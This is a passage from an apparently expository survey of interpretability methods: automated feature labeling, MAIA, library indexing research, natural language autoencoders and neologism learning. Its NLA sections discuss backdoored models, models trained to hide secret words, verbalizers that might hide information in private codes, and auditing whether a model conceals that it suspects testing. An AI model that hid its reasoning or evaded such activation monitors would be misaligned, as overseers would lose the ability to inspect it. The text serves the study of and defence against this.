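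In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) built labels from a direction's effect on the model's output. One method applies the model's final step directly to the direction to see which tokens it promotes, much like the logit lens. The other increases the direction's activation and records which tokens become more likely. In both cases, a language model then summarizes the tokens.

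One direction was active on sentences about business and competition, and made words about war more likely. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 directions where both labels had passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41 directions, gave different parts of the meaning for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one.

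Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a label predicted which inputs activated a unit, and whether it matched the text the model wrote when they increased the unit's activation. On Gemma-2, labels based on both kinds of evidence did 6% to 10% better than the best labels based on only one.

Output-based labels also helped activate directions that had appeared dead because nothing in the probing dataset activated them. Inputs based on those labels activated 62% of the apparently dead directions tried in one part of Gemma-2 and 9% in another. Most of the successful inputs were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so they show that a direction can become active but give little evidence of its role in ordinary text.

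These labels depend on the model's tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for features that words don't naturally express, such as position in a text. The unit that tracked position within a line might therefore be hard to label from either its favored tokens or a list of nouns.

### Showing the writer what doesn't count

A person shown only pictures of dogs in harnesses will probably label the unit "dogs", but adding pictures of dogs that don't activate it makes the harness stand out. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. They pair each strongly activating image with the most similar image for which the unit's activation is below average, and ask a model what the first set has that the second lacks.

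They tried this on 200 SAE directions, with three labels for each. The number of different labels among the 600 rose from 390 to 529. For all but one of the models that wrote labels, the new labels also matched the directions' activations significantly better, by up to about 18%.

Bouanani and colleagues use the same pairs to choose the final label. Let x be CLIP's vector for an activating image and y its vector for the similar but inactive image, both of length 1. The method computes

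v = x − γ(x · y)y

and looks for the label closest to the average of these vectors, weighted by activation. With γ = 1, it removes everything in x that points along y. This changed one label from "spider" to "spider web". But it also changed "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant, because the comparison images showed other animals and the subtraction removed too much of what made the elephant an animal. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

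This last step chooses from a list of the class names in the full ImageNet dataset plus the newly written labels. With γ = 1, between 59 and 95 of every 200 units received a new label, and the rest kept a class name. Adding the new labels raised the units' response to generated pictures of their labels by about 10% on average across the labeling methods, compared with 8% for labels written without contrasting images.

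The difference was larger for a model that examines pictures of skin, where the original list had only eight diagnoses. New labels improved the match with activations by 13% on average without contrasting pictures and by 35% with them. For one unit, most methods produced the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. Because the contrasting pictures were taken with the same technique, they helped the new method produce "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

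Contrast only works if the dataset has suitable pairs. If every dog in it wears a harness, no picture can show that the harness matters.

### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, an agent from 2024, can make the pictures it needs to test a label. It gives a language model tools to find images that activate a unit, generate new ones and edit them. For example, it can remove a harness from a picture, check the unit's activation, and plan its next test from the result. Atkinson and Feucht report that on artificial units with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools.

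Such experiments are impractical to run on every direction in a large SAE, so *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) selects the directions first. It picks them one at a time from an SAE with 8,192 directions, choosing each to reduce the remaining disagreement with an existing classifier. For a task with ten everyday classes, 34 directions were enough to match the classifier's accuracy. For skin diseases, the method selected 447 directions and remained about two percentage points less accurate than the classifier. MAIA then names only the selected directions, using up to 25 rounds of experiments for each.

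The gains that Stammer and colleagues measured come from the selection. They did not test the names systematically, and one of the names is probably wrong. MAIA named a direction "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The researchers recommend that a person check the names, which is realistic for 34 directions but not for 8,192. They also note that the method can't find a concept that has no direction in the SAE, since an agent can invent new inputs only for a unit it already has.

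### The writer's habits

Language models often write safe, general labels. Hoang and colleagues got labels such as "this image features a variety of objects in different settings", and reduced the problem by adding examples of bad answers to the instructions. Kopf and colleagues found that smaller models wrote generic labels, so they used a more capable one. But EleutherAI found that asking a model to reason step by step led it to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

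Efforts to get a clear label can also hide evidence that a unit has more than one meaning. Hoang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when a unit's images had no single theme, so they kept only the images that were most alike. This makes a clear label more likely, but if a unit has two meanings, it may remove every example of one of them. It may also prevent a refusal from which the researcher could have noticed the problem.

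A label can also be accurate but unhelpful. For the network that did modular addition with Fourier transforms, the examples would show pairs of numbers and their sums, so a language model would probably write "arithmetic". Kopf and colleagues accept that their labels may miss algorithms and other structures that are hard to describe in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is suitable for labels at all, because it depends on context and is vague. For example, "between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2003 is included.

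### Free wording in the library

Librarians debated whether to give up controlled terms long before language models existed. In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared 33 ways of indexing research papers, most of them on aerodynamics. Cleverdon's *The Cranfield Tests on Index Language Devices* (1967) ranks the indexing methods by a score out of 100, with higher scores when searches find relevant papers before irrelevant ones.

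| Index terms | Score |
|---|---|
| Single words from the papers, with different forms of a word merged | 65.8 |
| Single words from the papers, unchanged | 65.0 |
| Terms from a controlled list | 61.8 |
| Phrases from the papers, unchanged | 44.6 |

Uncontrolled single words did slightly better than controlled terms, which surprised many librarians. Uncontrolled phrases came last, probably because a search rarely uses exactly the same phrase as the index. Free-text labels are phrases or whole sentences, so a search tool should match their individual words or their meaning rather than their exact wording.

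Later studies instead measured what controlled terms add when people search in their own words. In *What Have We Got to Lose?* (2005), Tina Gross and Arlene Taylor ran real users' keyword searches in a university library catalog and checked which of the resulting records contained the keywords only in their subject headings. On average, about 36% of the results would have disappeared without the headings. Gross, Taylor and Daniel Joudrey repeated the study in *Still a Lot to Lose* (2015), after the library had added summaries and tables of contents to many records, and found that the loss was still about 27%.

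These findings are compatible with Cleverdon's, because free words can do well alone even if headings can still find records that free words miss. Gross and Taylor did not judge whether the lost records were relevant, so their figures measure how much the results would shrink, not how much useful material readers would lose.

The Cranfield words also had an advantage over unit labels because indexers took them from the papers, whose authors often used the same technical terms as the people searching. A unit has no author, so the labeler supplies all the words in its label.

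Free wording widens coverage, but it makes labels harder to compare and group. In the contrastive labeling example, each distinct label appeared about 1.5 times on average when 390 of the 600 labels were different, and about 1.1 times when 529 were. The more specific labels described their directions better, but there would be fewer exact matches for counting the directions related to animals or comparing two networks.

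Researchers can keep both kinds of label. The harness unit could have the description "straps across a dog's chest" and the list terms "dog" and "strap". The description shows a reader what the unit responds to, and the list terms let researchers count similar units across networks. Researchers can also create headings after the labels are written. Kopf and colleagues sorted PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL into 50 groups and had a language model give each one a name, such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs". This follows the principle of literary warrant, because a heading is created only when there are labels to put under it. However, grouping the labels can't restore anything they left out.

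## Translating activations into sentences

A language model that labels a unit from pictures or excerpts has to infer what the network computed from them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead starts from the activation itself and uses two language models. One turns the activation into a short English text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must contain much of the same information.

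*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. With NLAs, nobody lists concepts in advance or decides which units to label, so they are a good test of whether a vocabulary limit remains without a predefined list.

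### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the target model, the language model that researchers want to understand. The half that writes the text, called the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. A language model normally converts every token of a prompt into a list of numbers before the first layer, but at one position the researchers replace that list with the activation. The verbalizer then continues the prompt with four or five short passages, which make up the explanation.

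The other half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear transformation turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, z the explanation, and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess. Training minimizes the average of

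‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean of all activations. Guessing the mean every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect guesses give 1. Because the errors are squared, high values can sound better than they are. At an FVE of 0.7, the typical distance between guess and original is still √0.3, or 55%, of what it would be for someone who always guessed the mean.

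### How the verbalizer learns to write

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which nudges its guess toward the original activation. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts to see whether the error shrinks, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each into a guess, and training makes the explanations with smaller errors more likely. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely.

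This score does not require readable text. A string of nonsense syllables would score equally well if the reconstructor learned to decode it, and in some early runs the text gradually became garbled while FVE rose.

One precaution is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the information a language model would need to retain at the end of each one. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Without this step the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

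The other precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start's way of writing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. Leaving out some details of the scaling, the verbalizer maximizes

−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β · KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unusual wording has to improve the reconstruction enough to be worth its cost.

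Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much training as the last.

### Reading the explanations

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activations at the end of that line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit several times. The model then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

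In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, and even before the only plausible clue, a mention of vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.

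A fixed list probably wouldn't have led to this discovery. It might have contained "Russian", but the useful clue was that the model was treating Russian as the user's real first language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations on questions with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% after the warm start to 86% on one set of classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these questions, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are necessary.

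### Why not just ask?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It answers in free text, but somebody has to think of the question, as with a probe.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose contents they know. They might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and pair them with questions and answers about that topic. This requirement limits the training data to facts that researchers can arrange or check, and an oracle has to generalize from those to everything else.

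A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, it could have answered yes because the question made that plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up answer about making a brand name memorable. Verbalizers were a better starting point for oracles than an untrained copy of the model, but training the copy to reproduce the text just before the activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

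### What the score leaves out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. This may include noise, detail that doesn't fit into a short text, and information that the verbalizer can't express, but the FVE doesn't distinguish among them.

The explained part is also less impressive than it looks, because much of an activation depends on the last few words of the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions. A verbalizer could therefore get most of its score by conveying the recent text, without reporting anything the model had inferred from it.

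FVE is based on an average error, so it gives rare concepts little weight, just as SAE training does. But an NLA is better placed to overcome this. An SAE needs a separate direction for each rare concept, whereas the verbalizer learned the words for most of them in its original training as a language model.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs that explanations can become less useful even as their reconstruction score improves. They trained their NLAs for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and every test score improved in the first 100. After that, the explanations were less likely to include a plausible method for a math problem that the model had answered without writing any steps, and they became less informative about when a book was written. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. They suggest that longer training may replace information useful to people with information more useful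 to the reconstructor.

An NLA also reads only the layer it was trained for. In several models trained to keep a word secret, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the word more reliably from earlier layers. They then built a verbalizer that reads 28 layers at once, and it roughly matched or outperformed the original on their tests. But its reward still came from helping to reconstruct a single layer, so training did little to encourage descriptions of information that only the other layers contained.

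### The warm start as a hidden vocabulary

To get the warm-start summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt Claude to list the four or five features of the text that matter most for predicting what comes next, in about 5 to 15 words each. They suggest types of feature to consider, including grammar, genre, tone, logical dependencies and repeated patterns, and require the last feature to describe the end of the text. They admit that the prompt "leads the witness", because they ask Claude to imagine a model's internal processing instead of just summarizing the text.

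This is a set of categories, even though it isn't a list of names. It includes "formal historical style" and "this parenthesis needs closing", but has no obvious place for "the user seems to be lying" or "two conflicting goals". The verbalizer can still write about such things, as the Russian case shows, but it has to learn to do so during reinforcement learning, while the penalty pulls it back toward the style of the summaries. That style, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasted to the end of training.

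The summaries are also limited because Claude wrote them from the text, without access to the activation, so they describe what a reader would notice. If the target model's activation encodes something else, the warm start gives the verbalizer no example of how to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect the summaries to introduce unknown biases but did not study them carefully.

The best evidence that the starting point matters comes from a study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, as reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The study found that NLAs with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility. The reconstruction score evidently does not determine the wording, so the warm start can influence it.

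Researchers could measure this slant by training two NLAs on summaries with different emphases, such as grammar in one and people's intentions in the other, and comparing their explanations of the same activations. Claims that appeared in both would be less likely to come from the prompt.

### Private codes and copied text

A verbalizer could in theory score well without describing anything, either by hiding information in a private code or by quoting the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the explanations and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points each reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences reduced the FVE more, but that also removes real content.

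Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model outside the pair reworded 60 explanations. The median rewording shifted the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from an unrelated explanation. Shuffling the original words shifted it by 15%, as one would expect if the reconstructor reads ordinary sentences. However, 5% of the rewordings shifted it by over 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

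Copying is harder to rule out because the explanations sometimes quote the input, though the quotes are usually short. Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard NLA reproduced 2.8 tokens in a row on average.

Stronger evidence comes from feeding the same text to different models. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models, each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. At positions where the text was identical for all copies of a model, the explanations named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text can't account for this difference, so the verbalizer must have used the activations.

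Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizers activations that no input had produced. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the explanation mentioned "queen". Across thousands of such analogies, 80% to 87% of explanations named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves. Explanations almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizers respond fairly systematically to directions in activation space, even for vectors unlike those in their training.

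### What a model can't put into words

A model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a planted trigger that changes its behavior. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it. An NLA built from copies of that model might fail in the same way. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it has not yet been a problem in their audits.

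Bazzani and Mossing showed that NLA explanations can verbalize information in a model's activations that the model does not use when asked directly. They chose three facts about a text's author: age group, native language, and the historical period in which the author wrote. Qwen3-8B guessed each fact from the text itself, using 32 wordings of the question, and then from NLA explanations of a few activations recorded while it read the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

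But these facts have ordinary names. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the summaries for the warm start, so the verbalizer may have learned from a stronger model to mention a text's period or an author's first language. The experiment shows that NLAs can reveal knowledge a model doesn't report, but not that they can express a concept people have no word for.

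To express an alien concept, the verbalizer would have to describe it in a roundabout way or consistently use some odd phrase for it. A consistent odd phrase would raise the reconstruction score but also incur the penalty on unusual wording. If the verbalizer still used the phrase, a reader would probably take it for one of the NLA's many mistakes.

Each explanation also covers only one activation, so it reveals little about how a model organizes its concepts. For the model that represents the time of day as a position on a circle, an NLA might produce "around noon" for one activation and "late evening" for another. Both could be right, but neither would describe the circle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs do not reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it runs.

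### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For the carrot couplet, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, another cited a historical source that the text didn't mention.

False details in explanations tend to be close to the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the explanations' claims against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations for neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

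When the researchers deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a related one hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. A false name can apparently still indicate roughly what the activation represents. If the activation contains "a Korean king of roughly this period", naming the wrong king may bring the reconstructor closer than saying "a king" would. This is similar to labeling the harness unit "dog", except that the label here is too specific instead of too broad.

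Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the input. That may overstate the error rate, since a correct statement about what the model expected to come next could also count as unsupported. But many errors were clear. For example, when the input was about a musician whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three other names.

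The same explanations were useful. Lek and colleagues took pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model who lent the book, showing it only an explanation of one of the texts. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right explanation as with the explanation of the other text. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio grew to between three and eleven. So the explanations captured relations between things, which lists of nouns express badly.

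Studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant during training for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so their findings could both be right. Neither is evidence that more training of the same kind will fix the problem.

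Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final training phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. For an announcement by a Korean language program, the standard NLA wrongly named two universities, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation" that was probably at a university. This description is safer, but it could fit thousands of texts.

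### Flow-NLA and partial information

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction score, which can give no credit for true but partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation says only that it is horizontal. That rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and the lowest average error it can achieve with a guess of length 1 is

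2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, and "horizontal" earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right, so the explanation earns a reward. Training averages this reward over many noise levels.

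The table shows the share of claims that the input did not support or contradicted.

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were still about as useful for classifying the input. For predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly better on one model and slightly worse on the other two. The improvement is real, but most claims still lacked support. The new score also rewards anything that helps remove the noise, even if it is false.

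### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself, because an explanation can help the reconstructor recover an activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing. They imagine an explanation that names words associated with the activation, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the word "sorry" is enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space, the claim about bad news adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

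Denamganaï tested a version of this, using the reconstructor as the judge. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the original explanation with explanations of other conversations. The original led to a better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons, and its reconstruction also identified the right activation among 40 in 95% of cases. Denamganaï then compared the original with copies in which one claim had been falsified, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

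Geometry explains why. The reconstructor's guess is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one word moves the guess by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. The new error is then roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees

which is an increase of 0.06 degrees. Using the explanation of a different conversation adds about 24 degrees.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the experiment assumes that the original explanation is true, but Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, falsifying it replaces one error with another, and the judge has no reason to prefer either. The experiment also covers only one NLA, and only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. It did not test claims about what a model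 intends or believes, which matter more for safety.

Even so, the basic objection is sound. A good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to recover the activation. Other automatic labels have a similar limitation, but it is easier to overlook with NLAs because a fluent sentence about a model's motives reads as if the model had admitted to them.

### Editing an explanation to change behavior

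The main reply to Šekrst and Geld is that the explanations' words have predictable effects on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation for the carrot couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

d = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added a multiple of d to the model's activation at the end of the first line. With a large enough multiple, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually used "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were clumsy, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

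In a second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, then added the resulting difference to the activation. This produced more odd numbers and worked better than adding a random vector. It is better evidence than the couplet because the edit changed the reason for the choice without naming any particular number. The evidence is also fragile, since the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

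Šekrst and Geld accept these results but draw a weaker conclusion from them. Adding the difference may work like adding an instruction to the prompt. The model would then respond the same way whether the activation encoded a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a leaning toward even numbers.

The couplet experiment shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the model, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the activation correctly. Even if the original explanation had been wrong and the model had not planned a rhyme, the reconstructor might still have turned the change from "rabbit" to "mouse" into a push toward "mouse". Repeating the edit on activations where the model has no such plan would help show whether the effect depends on a correct explanation. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction is a stricter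 test. It had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Other evidence comes from outside the NLA, such as the faulty training data in the Russian case. Šekrst and Geld answer that such checks are missing where people need them most, because nobody can look up whether a model suspects it is being tested or is hiding a goal. They propose separating the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that says what it does, and treating the second part as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model supports it. A simple first experiment would be to edit the second part and steer the model with the difference.

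### The cost of reading everything

When training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full.

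Researchers read only a sample of token positions and can miss a concept by not looking at the right token. If 14% of positions reveal a secret word, eight positions chosen at random have about a 70% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% do, the chance is about 8%.

Torrielli and colleagues looked for better ways to choose which token positions to explain, using 4.7 million explanations from four open models. A simple rule based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the model's reply, usually worked better than measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining all of them. But they trained the rule on explanations already labeled as relevant or irrelevant to a known threat, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't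 have those labels.

Another way to save money is to average neighboring activations and explain the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal when a model had made up a fact, because the signs extended over the whole invented passage. But it made secret words harder to recover, because those were mostly readable at a single position.

Reusing an NLA also saves money. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest.

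### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits before releasing models, including to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Over the year to December 2026, its interpretability team shifted its focus from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason given in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is the concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less of its reasoning than it used to.

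Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behavior also often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted. NLAs, at least in their original form, are better suited to such investigations than to constant monitoring. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

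## Coining new words for a model's concepts

Natural language autoencoders, like the other methods so far, describe a model in words that people already have. In a February 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people also need neologisms, new words for concepts that have none. These would name both human concepts that people want to convey to a model and model concepts that people want to learn.

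### Why new words?

The argument's premise is that people and machines have different concepts. Evidence from AlphaZero and from comparisons between models and people only partly supports this.

Hewitt and colleagues also assume that people can't understand or control a concept without some way to refer to it. Researchers could use an identifier such as "direction 4,812" in a paper, but not in a request to the model, which has never learned what the identifier stands for.

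The most disputed premise in the argument for coining new words is that descriptions using existing words are either misleading or too long. A familiar word can mislead, as with the sentiment neuron, and a more careful description can run to a paragraph. English speakers have the same trouble translating the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which refers to warmth and coziness in company.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin words at a useful level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and gives the listener little information.

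### Can existing language describe everything?

Coining new words would be unnecessary if existing words could describe any concept, given enough of them. von Fintel and Matthewson (2008), in *Universals in semantics*, discuss a similar claim, Jerrold Katz's thesis that every language has a sentence for every proposition. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, reportedly has no word for "most", but a speaker can still talk about eating a "bigness" of the fish and leaving a "smallness". von Fintel and Matthewson conclude that the thesis fails in its strongest form, because a translation can lose subtler parts of the meaning, such as what a sentence takes for granted.

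Katz's thesis supports the objection less than it seems to, because it allows translators to coin words. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a language with no way to say "neutrinos lack mass", whose speakers would have to invent words or extend the meanings of old ones. Katz called this a temporary gap in vocabulary. His thesis is therefore about what a language could express, whatever its present vocabulary.

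Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". If a report mentions three concepts ten times each, and each takes 40 words to describe, repeating the descriptions takes 1,200 words. Defining a new word for each concept once and using it all ten times takes about 150.

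People do shorten descriptions in this way. *From partners to populations* (2021) reviews experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly describe the same images to each other. Their messages shrink to short labels that outsiders often can't understand, and speakers return to long descriptions with a new partner. Besides saving time, labels may make people's concepts more alike. *Mind Melds* found this effect with nonsense labels, even though nobody used them to communicate.

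A word can also help a language model more than its definition does. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, gave models three examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy substantially more than adding a description. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither helped. "XNOR" is about 15 times rarer in text than "XOR", so models may not have learned the word well enough.

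Brevity is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that understanding AI is impossible without them. Somebody has to find a description before a new word can abbreviate it.

### Training a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The method adds one embedding, the list of numbers that a model receives in place of a token:

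1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an unrelated word.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." The spelling "~short" is for the researchers' convenience, since the model receives only the embedding.
3. Pair each request with an answer that shows the concept and with one of the model's usual answers.
4. Freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new embedding.

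In the simplest version, training minimizes the average of

−log p(answer showing the concept | request containing the new word)

Training worked better when it also rewarded the model for preferring this answer to its usual one. After training, anyone can use the word in a prompt, and the model behaves exactly as before without it.

They trained words for seven simple concepts, using answers that a stronger model had written to 700 questions. They then tested the words on 100 other questions and measured

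gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

For single-sentence answers, the score is the number of sentences. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training answers averaged 1.2, and the answers to requests with the new word averaged 1.9. The word therefore closed 98% of the gap between the usual answers and the training answers (41.0 of 41.7 sentences).

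### Asking the model what the word means

The training data contained no definitions, but Gemma could often give some description of a word's meaning. After learning one word from examples of incorrect answers, it described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these descriptions self-verbalizations.

To check these descriptions, the researchers used plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a request with its description and measures how much of the gap the description closes. They tested both single synonyms and longer descriptions. For the longer ones, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more powerful model, turned the answers into an instruction.

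| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
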